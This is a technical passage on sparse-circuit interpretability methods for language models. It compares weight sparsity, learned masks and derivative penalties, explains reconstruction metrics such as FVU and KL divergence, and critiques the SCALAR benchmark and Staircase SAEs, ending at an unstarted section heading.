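The sparse network is itself the object being explained, so there is no reconstruction error. Sparsity instead reduces the network's capability, which Gao and colleagues measure by the loss on the training text. They plot this loss against the number of edges in the smallest circuits that can perform simple Python tasks.

Making fewer weights nonzero while keeping the total number fixed shrinks the circuits but worsens the loss, so the model moves along the frontier between capability and interpretability. Widening the network with the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both circuit size and loss, which moves the frontier itself. At equal loss, circuits in a sparse model were about a sixteenth the size of those in a dense one.

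Extra width helps because it gives training more choice about where to put the same number of nonzero weights. Doubling the width quadruples the number of entries in each matrix, and a wider network can always reproduce a narrower one by leaving the additional neurons unused. Doubling the width also doubles the number of neurons, so with the number of nonzero weights fixed, each neuron has half as many connections on average.

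However, the frontier depends on how interpretability is measured. Gao and colleagues also tested whether each node in a circuit could be limited to two values, which would make it easier to explain. The results were noisy, but more nonzero weights generally made this easier, even though they made circuits larger. Training on more text improved the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

The frontier has so far moved only within a limited range of model sizes. Gao and colleagues found it hard to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, still lists this as an unsolved problem.

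### Why zeros are expensive

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of comparable capability, even when only a thousandth of their weights are nonzero.

Excluding embeddings, Drori's 4,096-wide model has 1,024 times as many weights as the 128-wide one, although most of them are zero. If the hardware doesn't skip multiplications by zero, the wider model needs about a thousand times as much computation per token.

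Graphics processors are poor at skipping zeros. They get most of their speed from units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights are scattered across the matrix. On an Nvidia H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second. The rest of the chip is more flexible but performs about 60 trillion, so it is the better choice only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero. Nvidia's chips also have a mode for matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four, but it at most doubles the speed.

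Another problem in training is that the optimiser needs a gradient for every weight to determine which zeroed weights should become nonzero again. AdamW also keeps two running averages for each weight. Gao and colleagues tried storing only the most important averages, but this made training noticeably worse.

Better software could make training sparse networks more efficient. Drori's code trained them about three times as fast as the version OpenAI released. But Gao and colleagues argue that sparse networks can never be fully as efficient as dense ones, because even a purpose-built chip would need extra space for the wiring that carries each weight to the right place. In their announcement, they set the more modest goal of one fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3. They also propose extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, which take much less compute to run.

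### Applying weight sparsity to an existing model

A sparse network trained from scratch does not explain any model that people already use. To connect sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside a dense one with the same number of layers and place a bridge between them before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which maps the dense model's residual stream $h_i^{\text{d}}$ to the sparse model's, $h_i^{\text{s}}$, and a linear decoder $g_i$, which maps $h_i^{\text{s}}$ back. A bridge is like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations.

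This brings reconstruction error back. One term in the training loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_i \text{NMSE}\left(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}}),\,h_i^{\text{s}}\right) + \text{NMSE}\left(g_i(h_i^{\text{s}}),\,h_i^{\text{d}}\right)$$

where NMSE is the normalised squared error. Its second part plays the same role as FVU does for a dictionary, since it measures how much of the dense model's activity the sparse model fails to reproduce.

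Two more terms penalise any difference between the original dense model's predictions and those of a mixture of the two models. In one, the dense model runs the first blocks, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model runs the rest. In the other, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. A four-layer model has eight blocks and therefore 256 possible mixtures of sparse and dense blocks. Training covers only the sixteen that switch once, starting at a bridge, so good results on those don't guarantee that all the others work.

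The evidence for the bridges is preliminary. In a sparse model with a bridge to a four-layer dense one, Gao and colleagues picked a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They changed its value as if a string had opened with a single quote, translated the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A second experiment used a channel that distinguishes "while True" from "return True", and the probability of a colon rose less steeply.

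These experiments show that the two channels correspond to meaningful directions in the dense model. They are weaker evidence that the two models compute in the same way, since an ordinary SAE can also find directions that change a model's output as expected. The bridges give some reason to expect similar computations, because the activations have to match before every block. If the sparse model did a step of the computation in a different layer than the dense model, the bridge error would be higher between those two layers.

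*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* starts from the existing weights instead. It approximates each matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices, chosen to minimise

$$\mathbb E_h\,\|hW - hAB\|_2^2 \qquad \text{with} \qquad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le K$$

where $h$ is a typical input and $K$ is the number of nonzero weights allowed. Here too the cost is an approximation error, and it builds up from layer to layer. When the method replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, the loss on new text was 3.90. Further training of only the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same 26.77 million nonzero weights reached 3.45. The decomposition used less than 1% as many tokens.

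The comparison somewhat favours the decomposition, because its token count leaves out the text on which GPT-2 was originally trained. The further training also minimises the loss on text, not the distance from GPT-2, so the improvement from 3.90 to 3.44 does not show that the result became a more accurate description of GPT-2. About 32% of the weights are still nonzero, compared with 0.1% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. The result does suggest that moderate weight sparsity can be achieved without training from scratch, but it leaves open whether the same approach works when only 0.1% of the weights are nonzero, which is much harder.

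### The three methods compared

The table compares the methods as Drori, Farnik and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues used them. The reconstruction errors in the first two columns are not equivalent, because only the mask's error includes the effect of removing connections.

| | Learned mask | Derivative penalty | Weight sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Latents of attention SAEs and a CLT | Latents of two SAEs around an MLP | Neurons, attention channels and residual channels |
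| Missing connections | Exactly zero | Close to zero | Exactly zero |
| Connections across tokens | Fixed | Different on each token | Fixed |
| Scope | A whole small model, with the original's attention patterns | One MLP | A whole new model, including its attention patterns |
| Not counted | Dense input from the token embedding | Derivatives below the threshold | Dense table of next-token scores |
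| Cost in accuracy | Higher reconstruction error | Higher reconstruction error, mainly in the output SAE | Higher loss on text, plus reconstruction error if there are bridges |
| Cost in computation | About a billion switches for Pythia-70m | About 9% more time than two ordinary SAEs | 100 to 1,000 times that of a comparable dense model |

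## Measuring the cost in unexplained variance

A learned mask and a derivative penalty both make dictionaries reconstruct activations less accurately. The usual measure of this error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). A single FVU figure combines errors from several sources, some of them unrelated to removing connections.

### Fraction of variance unexplained

For an activation vector $x$ with reconstruction $\hat x$ and average value $\bar x$,

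$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar x\|^2}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error divided by the average squared error from always predicting the mean. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, predicting the mean gives 1, and anything worse gives more than 1. Some papers instead report explained variance, which *SynthSAEBench* (2026) defines as 1 minus the FVU.

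Suppose a two-dimensional activation takes the values $(3,1)$, $(3,-1)$, $(-3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$ on four tokens. The mean is $(0,0)$, and each vector's squared distance from it is $9+1=10$. A dictionary that reconstructs the first coordinate exactly but always outputs zero for the second has a squared error of 1 on every token, so its FVU is $1/10=0.1$.

### Excess FVU

Drori's dictionaries reconstruct twelve activations in Pythia-70m, the attention output and the MLP output of each layer. Some of these are harder to reconstruct than others, even without any limit on connections. He therefore also trains standard dictionaries on the same activations and subtracts their FVU. The difference is the excess FVU. Two invented cases show why this matters:

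| Activation | FVU, standard | FVU, sparsely connected | Excess FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early MLP output | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A late MLP output | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Going by FVU alone, the late layer looks worse. But the sparsely-connected model adds three times as much error in the early layer.

The subtraction is fair only if the standard dictionaries match the sparse model in number of active latents $k$, width and number of training tokens. A scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to TopK SAEs on GPT-4 gives an idea of how much a mismatch in $k$ could matter. For 32,768 latents, the law gives a normalised error of about 0.52 with $k=16$ and 0.47 with $k=32$. If the sparse model had 16 active latents and the baseline had 32, about 0.05 of the excess error would come from the mismatch in $k$. Training the baseline on too few tokens has the opposite effect, understating the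 error that sparse connections add.

Transcoders trained with the same sparsity penalty can have very different numbers of active latents. In *DifFRACT* (2026), transcoders for the image generator FLUX.1[dev] had 137 to 584 active latents per token on the image side of the model, with normalised errors of 0.04 to 0.23. With the same penalty, transcoders for another generator, SD3.5-medium, had lower errors, 0.013 to 0.062, but 867 to 2,986 active latents. TopK avoids this mismatch because it sets the number of active latents, $k$, directly.

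Excess FVU also does not show the total error. If a standard dictionary has an FVU of 0.60 and the excess is 0.05, the sparse model still leaves 65% of the variance unexplained.

### Three sources of error

One can split the FVU of a sparsely-connected model into three parts:

$$\text{FVU}(C) = \underbrace{F_{\text{std}}}_{\text{dictionary}} + \underbrace{\left(F_{\text{all}} - F_{\text{std}}\right)}_{\text{build-up}} + \underbrace{\left(\text{FVU}(C) - F_{\text{all}}\right)}_{\text{removed connections}}$$

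$F_{\text{std}}$ is the FVU of standard dictionaries, which take the original model's activations as input. $F_{\text{all}}$ is the FVU when each dictionary depends on earlier reconstructions but every connection is on. With invented figures, the split looks like this:

| Model | FVU | Increase | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dictionaries | 0.25 | 0.25 | The dictionary's own error |
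| All connections kept | 0.40 | 0.15 | Errors that build up from layer to layer |
| $C = 100$ | 0.46 | 0.06 | Removed connections |

The excess FVU is 0.21, of which 0.15 is present before training removes any connections. Restoring all the removed connections would recover less than a third of the excess, so the total alone doesn't show that 100 connections per latent are too few.

Each row comes from a separately trained model, so the split is only approximate. The vanilla pass, which gives the same dictionaries the original activations, can refine it. If the second row's dictionaries had an FVU of 0.28 in that pass, 0.03 of the 0.15 would come from having to work in both passes and 0.12 from inaccurate inputs. The Jacobian penalty sweep measures only an increase like the 0.03.

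Measuring $F_{\text{all}}$ properly requires a run with the mask fixed at one everywhere. A run with a mask penalty of zero is only a substitute, since training can still turn connections off.

A wider dictionary would probably not eliminate the dictionary's own error. In the scaling law of Gao and colleagues, about 0.21 of the 0.52 at $k=16$ would remain no matter how many latents the SAE had. They suggest that some of the activations may be unstructured noise or have a structure that SAEs are not suited to.

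### How errors build up

Excess FVU levels off above zero because connections can only pass on what the upstream latents represent. If the first layer's dictionary loses some information, turning on every connection to the second layer doesn't recover it, and the errors accumulate in later layers.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues measured this build-up in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained a transcoder for each MLP, leaving the other layers unchanged. Replacing one MLP with its transcoder raised the model's loss on text, originally 2.71, by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, depending on $k$. Replacing all four at once raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four times the single-layer increase would be 0.52 to 0.76, so adding the four errors together accounts for most of the total. The rest presumably comes from transcoders receiving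 inputs they weren't trained on.

Such inputs can do far more damage when transcoders are trained together. Bushnaq and colleagues trained one set of transcoders jointly on the original model's activations and another on the outputs of earlier transcoders.

| Inputs in training | Loss increase with the same inputs | Loss increase with the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
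| Activations with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |

They conclude that the transcoders in the second row had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of approximating each MLP. A low error in the sparsely-connected pass is therefore not enough to show that each dictionary is accurate on its own. Drori trains the same weights in both passes, which should limit this compensation. Reporting the FVU of both passes would show how well this works.

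*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung et al., 2026) replaced the residual stream at four layers of Pythia-1.4B with SAE reconstructions. This raised the loss by much less than the sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone, especially for small $k$. The four SAEs probably lose much of the same information, so the sum counts its effect more than once. One therefore has to measure the combined effect directly instead of predicting it from single-layer errors.

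When Ameisen and colleagues study a single prompt, they prevent reconstruction errors from building up. They compute the dictionaries' error at each layer and token and add it back, so the activations match the original model's exactly. These errors appear in the graph as nodes with no incoming edges, so their contribution remains unexplained.

### Drori's sweep

Drori did six training runs with $k=16$, each with a different mask penalty, and each ended with a different $C$. FVU fell as $C$ rose. The excess FVU also fell at first but then levelled off above zero, which he attributes to errors that build up even with full connectivity. The total FVU remained high because the standard dictionaries already reconstructed the activations poorly.

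The fall in FVU is only a weak test of the method, since more connections should help any working implementation. The plateau is more informative because it marks the point after which further connections barely help, and better dictionaries or more accurate inputs would matter more.

Dead latents make the results harder to interpret. For the run with $C$ of about 100, Drori measured the share of alive latents in each dictionary and was unhappy with what he found. He notes that a dictionary with fewer than 12.5% of its latents alive has fewer than 512 usable latents, which is less than the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Such a dictionary can't give each concept its own latent if the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

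About as many latents died in the vanilla pass as in the standard dictionaries, so he suspects a basic problem in his training setup rather than in the idea of sparse connections. But more died in the sparsely-connected pass, which could be a separate problem caused by the method.

The share of alive latents was similar in all six runs, so dead latents are unlikely to explain why FVU falls as $C$ rises, but they probably raise the whole curve. They may also account for some of the excess, because the standard dictionaries have more alive latents than the sparsely-connected pass does. With fewer dead latents overall, the baseline would improve too, so the excess could rise or fall.

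Drori calls the curves fine but not amazing, and says the results barely changed his view of whether the approach can work. He also doubts that his graphs offer much more insight than the largest virtual weights between standard SAEs, though he did not have time to compare them. His caution seems right, because the sweep shows that one can train such a model but not how much of its error comes from having few connections.

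For dead latents, he suggests restarting them during training or adding the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues used. That loss trains a group of dead latents to predict the error left by the active ones, so the dead latents receive a gradient and can become useful again. Gao and colleagues also initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it writes. A collaborator had already added the auxiliary loss to Drori's code, but the published runs did not use it.

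To reduce the FVU, he suggests wider dictionaries and BatchTopK. He also considers passing the upstream dictionaries' errors on to later layers, as Marks and colleagues did in 2024. Training could then favor larger errors, since information in the error term reaches later latents without passing through the mask. Treating the errors as constants when computing gradients would remove that pressure. But the errors would still be a dense input that $C$ does not count, like the one from the token embedding, so part of the improvement in FVU would come from the graph explaining less of each latent's input. Computing the errors would also require the original model's activations.

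His last remedy is for feature splitting, which inflates $C$ when one broad concept is spread over many narrow latents. He recommends Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the input, so that the smallest group learns broad concepts. But a dictionary with both an "animal" latent and an "elephant" latent may reconstruct activations less well, because what they share is counted twice.

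### When variance is a poor guide

FVU weights each direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it. This is a problem in models with massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries of the vector on a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction in the middle layers often has more than 90% of the variance. If that direction's share is $w_1$, then

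$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so the FVU outside that direction is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported FVU, where $w_1$ is the main direction's share of the total variance. In Pythia-160m, $w_1$ is 93.4%, so the factor is about 15. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the main direction.

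In the four-token example, for instance, changing the first coordinate's values from 3 and −3 to 30 and −30 would lower the FVU from 0.1 to about 0.001, even though the dictionary would still lose the second coordinate completely.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because the excess shrinks by the same factor. If the main direction has 99% of the variance, an excess of 0.20 in the other directions is only 0.002 overall. Drori's dictionaries reconstruct attention and MLP outputs rather than the residual stream, so the problem is probably worst for the early MLPs, which produce the massive activations.

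Leaving out the first token is sometimes enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces the main direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. Reporting the FVU of what remains after removing the main direction is more reliable. Rescaling each activation vector to the same length, as Gao and colleagues do, also helps. Delisle and Tan found that, for one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the main direction was 10.9 times the total FVU before rescaling and 1.03 times afterwards. FVU figures from papers that prepare activations differently are therefore not comparable.

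### Measuring the effect on predictions

Even without massive activations, a direction with little variance can strongly affect the output. A small component of a model's activations might determine whether the model predicts "is" or "are", yet omitting it from the reconstruction would barely change the FVU. Researchers therefore also insert the reconstructions into the model and measure how its predictions change.

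There are two common measures. The first is the increase in cross-entropy loss, which is how much worse the model predicts the actual next token. The second is the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities $p$ and the modified model's probabilities $q$:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero only if the two models' probabilities are identical, but the change in cross-entropy can be zero even if the modified model behaves differently. Suppose the original gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the modified model gives both 0.5, and each word follows half the time. The cross-entropy loss falls because the modified model predicts the text better, even though its probabilities differ from the original's by a KL divergence of about 0.37 nats.

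A third measure, loss recovered, compares the increase in loss from using the reconstructed activations with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues criticise it because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor dictionary gets a high score. Their largest GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2% by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute. Small differences in loss can be important. In the four-layer model of Bushnaq and colleagues, an increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.72 was equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute, and an increase to 2.84 was equivalent to losing 73%.

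One method can have a higher FVU than another and still change the model's predictions less. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the output. These sparsified MLPs had a much higher FVU than transcoders but a lower KL divergence. Adding a direct path from the MLP's input reduced the FVU and left the KL divergence about the same, so some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, since the linear map was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence.

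Poduval and colleagues found a similar reversal without training on the model's predictions. They used a linear map to predict each selected layer's activations from an earlier layer, then trained SAEs only on the remainder. These SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. But they preserved the model's loss better at every $k$ when all SAEs received the original activations. When later SAEs instead received the reconstructions from earlier ones, the SAEs trained on the remainder did better only at $k=160$ and above.

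Training on predictions alone has drawbacks too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes SAEs trained to match a model's output instead of its activations. These SAEs used fewer latents for a high-variance direction that hardly affected the output, but they varied between training runs and could route the computation differently from the original model. A sparse circuit model should therefore have both a low FVU and a low KL divergence.

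Drori reports only FVU. Measuring how the reconstruction error affects predictions would take little extra work, since the starting vector and the reconstructed outputs add up to the final residual stream, from which the model computes next-token probabilities.

### When the correct dictionary looks worse

A lower FVU at the same L0 does not necessarily mean a better dictionary. In a hypothetical case, a dictionary is limited to one latent per token, and the data contain two perpendicular features of size 1. Both features are present on eight of ten tokens, and each appears alone on one of the other two.

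With one latent for each feature, the dictionary misses one feature on each of the eight tokens, so its total squared error is 8. A single latent for the sum of the two features reconstructs those eight tokens perfectly. On each of the other two tokens, its best reconstruction is half of each feature, which gives an error of 0.5, so its total error is 1. The mixed latent has much lower error, but it represents neither feature by itself.

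In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found this effect in a larger toy model with 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to five active latents reached a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the 50 true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. The correct dictionary would look clearly worse on a plot of sparsity against reconstruction error. They also proved that when L0 is too low, gradient descent moves an SAE away from the true features even if it starts there.

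When L0 matched the true number of active features, the SAE learned all the features correctly. Too low an L0 caused mixing in every latent. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, SAEs were best at detecting known concepts at an L0 of around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The right L0 for Pythia-70m is unknown, but Drori's value of 16 could well be too low.

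A limit on connections might create the same incentive. If a downstream latent depends on two correlated features but can keep only one connection, an upstream latent that mixes them would be a more useful input than a latent for either feature alone. $C$ and FVU could then both look good while the latents became harder to understand. This is a conjecture, but one can test it in a toy model where the true features and connections are known.

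An SAE can explain most of the variance without recovering the true features, even when its L0 is correct. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes synthetic activations with 3,200 true features, about 20 of them active at a time. SAEs with the correct width and L0 explained 67% to 73% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered almost none of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the test.

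### Plotting the trade-off

An honest plot of FVU against $C$ needs the following:

1. The same L0 at every point and in the baseline. Repeating the curve at a second, higher L0 would help to show whether the first was too low.
2. A baseline of the same type and width, trained on the same number of tokens. Its FVU should appear as a horizontal line, so that readers can see the total error as well as the excess.
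3. A second line for a run with every connection fixed on. The gap between the two lines is mainly the build-up of errors, and the gap between the second line and the curve is the cost of removing connections.
4. The share of alive latents in every run, in both passes and in the baseline, with the number of tokens used to check. If it falls along with $C$, some of the rise in FVU may come from having fewer latents.
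5. Several random starts for each point. The spread in FVU shows whether the differences between neighbouring points are real. The latents need a separate comparison, because similar FVUs can come from very different dictionaries. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starts, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no close match in another.
6. The KL divergence or the increase in cross-entropy loss with all the reconstructions inserted at once, since single-layer figures leave out the build-up.

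## Comparing models by cutting connections in order

Ordinary and Jacobian SAEs have no mask, so they have no exact number of connections. In November 2025, Fillingham and colleagues published SCALAR, a benchmark that keeps only the strongest connections between a pair of SAEs and measures how much this changes the model's predictions. A low score is better and means that the pair preserves the predictions with few connections.

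Most of the experiments use a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare. Its residual stream has 64 dimensions. Each ordinary TopK SAE has 512 latents, so a pair of SAEs has $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ possible connections, or edges.

### Ranking the edges

To decide which edges to cut first, one treats each downstream latent as a function $f$ of the upstream latents: decode the upstream latents, run the part of the model between the two SAEs, and encode the result. A method called integrated gradients then divides the value of $f$ among the upstream latents. If upstream latent $i$ has activation $v_i$, its share is

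$$a_i = v_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}(z\,v)\,dz$$

As $z$ goes from 0 to 1, all the upstream activations rise together from zero to their actual values. The shares add up to the total change in $f$ over this range.

Suppose a downstream latent equals $\text{ReLU}(2a+b-1)$ and the upstream latents $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so the downstream latent is 2. Along the path it stays at 0 until $z = 1/3$, so the gradients of 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$ apply to only two thirds of the path, and the shares are $4/3$ and $2/3$. Multiplying each activation by its gradient at the end point would instead give 2 and 1, which add up to 3 rather than 2.

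Fillingham and colleagues approximate the integral coarsely, with five terms. In this example, five evenly spaced terms would give a total of 1.8 or 2.4 instead of 2, depending on where in each interval one takes the gradient. They repeat the calculation at 576 points in the training data and rank each edge by the root mean square of its shares, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

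### Cutting the edges

Each downstream latent now has its own list of permitted inputs and needs its own forward pass. For each one, the procedure is:

1. Set every upstream latent that is not on the list to zero, at all tokens.
2. Decode what is left, run the part of the model between the SAEs, and encode the result.
3. Keep the value of this one downstream latent and discard the others.

Downstream latents with no remaining edges stay at zero. The collected values then go through the downstream decoder and the rest of the model, and the KL divergence measures how far the resulting predictions are from the original model's. Averaging this divergence over 50 prompts at each of 35 edge counts, from 1 to 262,144, gives an ablation curve.

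This test includes the effect on predictions, which Drori did not measure. But it covers only one pair of SAEs at a time. The upstream SAE always receives the original model's activations, so errors can't build up over many layers as they do in his sparsely-connected pass. The cut-down model also differs slightly from a real TopK SAE because TopK is applied separately in each pass, so the collected values can include more active latents than the SAE would allow.

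Scoring one pair took about 100 minutes on an Apple M4 computer. Computing the rankings for the whole toy model took up to 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU. The number of forward passes grows with the number of downstream latents, so larger dictionaries need much more compute to score.

In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues already used almost the same ranking and cutting procedure on a different set of units. They searched for the smallest number of edges that preserved a given accuracy or loss, rather than scoring a whole curve.

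### The absolute and relative scores

The absolute score is the area under the ablation curve, and the relative score divides that area by the number of possible edges $E$:

$$S_{\text{abs}} = \int_1^{n_{\max}} \text{KL}(n)\,dn, \qquad S_{\text{rel}} = \frac{S_{\text{abs}}}{E}$$

For a TopK pair in the toy model, $n_{\max}$ and $E$ are both 262,144, so the relative score is the average KL divergence along the curve. Around the last transformer block, for example, the absolute score is 188,000 and the average is 0.72 nats.

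Most of the area comes from graphs with too many connections to read. Drori expects obvious gains in readability below about twenty connections per latent. With 512 downstream latents, that is about 10,000 edges, or 4% of the horizontal axis. Half of the axis covers graphs with more than 256 connections per latent. A pair could therefore be clearly better in the readable range and still get a worse score. The number of edges needed to stay within a chosen KL divergence, as in the 2024 work, would be more useful to someone who wants to read the graph.

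### Staircase SAEs

Along with the benchmark, Fillingham and colleagues introduced Staircase SAEs, which reduce connections by reusing latents across layers. Separately trained SAEs can use different latents at each layer to represent the same feature, which adds edges to the graph. If the same latent is available at two layers, one edge could be enough to carry the feature forward.

All Staircase SAEs in a model share one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix. The first SAE uses the first 512 latents, and each later SAE adds 512 more. In the toy model, the last of the five SAEs uses 2,560 latents. Each SAE has its own biases, and a large negative encoder bias can turn off an earlier latent that is no longer useful. The separate biases add only about 1.5% to the number of parameters.

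*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) had earlier shared one dictionary across all layers. Staircase SAEs let the dictionary grow instead, which makes sense if many features are new at each layer. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) supports this premise, finding that more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers, under a strict similarity threshold (a correlation of at least 0.95).

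In the trained Staircase SAEs, 55% to 75% of the latents active at any given layer came from earlier layers' chunks. When Fillingham and colleagues prevented later layers from updating the earlier chunks, this reuse almost vanished and the SAEs performed worse than ordinary ones. The early latents are useful in later layers because training adapts them to several layers at once.

### Results in the toy model

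Jacobian SAEs, which are trained with a penalty on large derivatives between latents, had mixed results across single MLPs. Compared with TopK SAEs, their score was seven times as high at layer 0 (the first layer), 24.5% lower at layer 1, 9.6% lower at layer 2 and 14% higher at layer 3. Fillingham and colleagues suspect that they tuned the penalty poorly at layer 0. The scores there are also tiny: the average KL divergence was about 0.026 nats for the Jacobian SAEs and 0.004 for the TopK SAEs. However, the researchers tried twelve penalty strengths and reported the best one for each layer, which favours the Jacobian SAEs.

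They also report totals over all four layers, but these contain an arithmetic error. The tables give early-layer scores in units of 10,000 and later-layer scores in units of 100,000, and every reported total equals the sum of the printed numbers without conversion. The table below shows how the totals change when the scores are converted to a common unit. A feedforward block is an MLP with its normalisation and skip connection, and a transformer block also includes attention.

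| Compared with TopK | Score | Reported total | Total in a common unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, across an MLP | Both | 8.54% better | 1% better |
| Staircase, across a feedforward block | Absolute | 19.24% better | 3% better |
| Staircase, across a feedforward block | Relative | 59.67% better | 52% better |
| Staircase, across a transformer block | Absolute | 29.46% worse | 64% worse |
| Staircase, across a transformer block | Relative | 63.15% better | 72% better |

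The error, in the version that Fillingham and colleagues posted on 10 November 2025, gives the later layers a tenth of the weight they should have. After correction, Jacobian SAEs have a 1% advantage, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so this test gives no evidence that they are better overall. For Staircase SAEs across transformer blocks, the correction increases the disagreement between the two scores.

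### Why the two scores disagree

The disagreement comes from the number of possible edges. With blocks counted from zero, the Staircase SAE before block $k$ has $512(k+1)$ latents and the one after it has $512(k+2)$. The pair therefore has $(k+1)(k+2)$ times as many possible edges as a TopK pair, and the relative score is divided by that factor. The scores in this table are in units of 10,000.

| Transformer block | Possible edges, relative to TopK | TopK, absolute | Staircase, absolute | Change in absolute score | Change in relative score |
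|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 37.4 | 34.8 | 7% lower | 53% lower |
| 1 | 6 times | 26.2 | 43.1 | 65% higher | 73% lower |
| 2 | 12 times | 33.7 | 69.9 | 107% higher | 83% lower |
| 3 | 20 times | 18.8 | 42.4 | 126% higher | 89% lower |

At the last block, the Staircase pair's absolute score is 2.26 times the TopK pair's. Dividing by 20 gives 0.113, which corresponds to the reported 89% reduction. In the last three blocks, the relative gain comes entirely from the denominator, since the Staircase pair did worse than the TopK pair when both could keep the same number of edges. At block 0, the Staircase pair did slightly better in that comparison.

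Adding dead latents to a TopK pair would have a similar effect. Adding enough to make the TopK pair at the last block as wide as the Staircase pair would not change its computation or its absolute score, but its relative score would fall by 95%, more than the Staircase pair's 89%.

The relative score is also distorted because the ablation curves stop at 262,144 edges for every pair, while the last Staircase pair has 5.2 million possible edges. Its relative score divides the area under the first 5% of the curve by the length of the whole curve, which treats the KL divergence as zero for all larger edge counts. The divergence can't be zero there, because the SAEs' reconstruction errors remain even when no edges are cut. If it were 0.2 nats over the rest of the curve, for example, the relative gain at the last block would be 62% instead of 89%.

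*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find the circuit behind a task, also uses an area under a curve but avoids both problems. Its curves run from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them, and the competing methods choose edges from the same graph, so the total number of edges is the same for each method.

Fillingham and colleagues make a reasonable case for normalising. They argue that a Staircase pair inherently permits more connections, which raises its absolute score, and that dividing by the number of possible edges makes the comparison fairer. Some general definitions of sparsity also support normalising. Two of the criteria in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) are that adding zeros to a list of numbers should make it sparser, and that duplicating the whole list should leave its sparsity unchanged. A raw count of edges fails the second criterion,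 because duplicating a graph doubles the count.

But duplicating a graph also doubles the work of reading it, because someone who wants to understand a circuit has to examine the edges that are present, however many others were possible. The absolute score is therefore better for judging which pair needs fewer edges, as long as both curves cover the same edge counts. The relative score shows roughly what share of its possible connections a pair needs. It is safe for ranking pairs only if they have the same number of possible edges, and then it gives the same ranking as the absolute score.

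The absolute score could still be biased against Staircase SAEs if wider dictionaries need more edges for reasons unrelated to sharing latents. Comparing each Staircase pair with a TopK pair of the same width would show whether they do. Fillingham and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 2,560 latents, but only to compare reconstruction quality.

The results are more favourable to Staircase across feedforward blocks, where its pairs have only twice as many possible edges as TopK's. Its absolute score was 55% lower than TopK's at block 0, a real gain, but 2% to 10% higher at the other three blocks. At those three blocks, its relative score was 45% to 49% lower, slightly less than the 50% reduction that doubling the number of possible edges would produce by itself.

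### Results in GPT-2 Small

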